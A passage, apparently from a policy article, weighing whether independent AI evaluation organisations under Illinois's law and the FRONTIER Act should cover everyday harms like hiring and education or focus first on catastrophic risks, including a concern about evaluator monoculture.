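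Another worry is that evaluators think too much alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite CDT researchers' warning about a "monoculture" of people who move in the same circles and share ideas about which dangers matter. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophes, but far more people will encounter AI when it screens their job application or teaches their children. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to check those uses as well. Their own employers are involved in AI evaluation and would gain from a wider market, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

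The case for starting with catastrophes is that other regulators already deal with discrimination in hiring, while hardly anyone outside the developers can check for the worst risks. A few dozen experts covering every use of AI would also have little time for each one. A fund could study everyday harms with a separate budget and separate staff, such as teachers and employment lawyers, who are much easier to find than people who can test the most advanced models.
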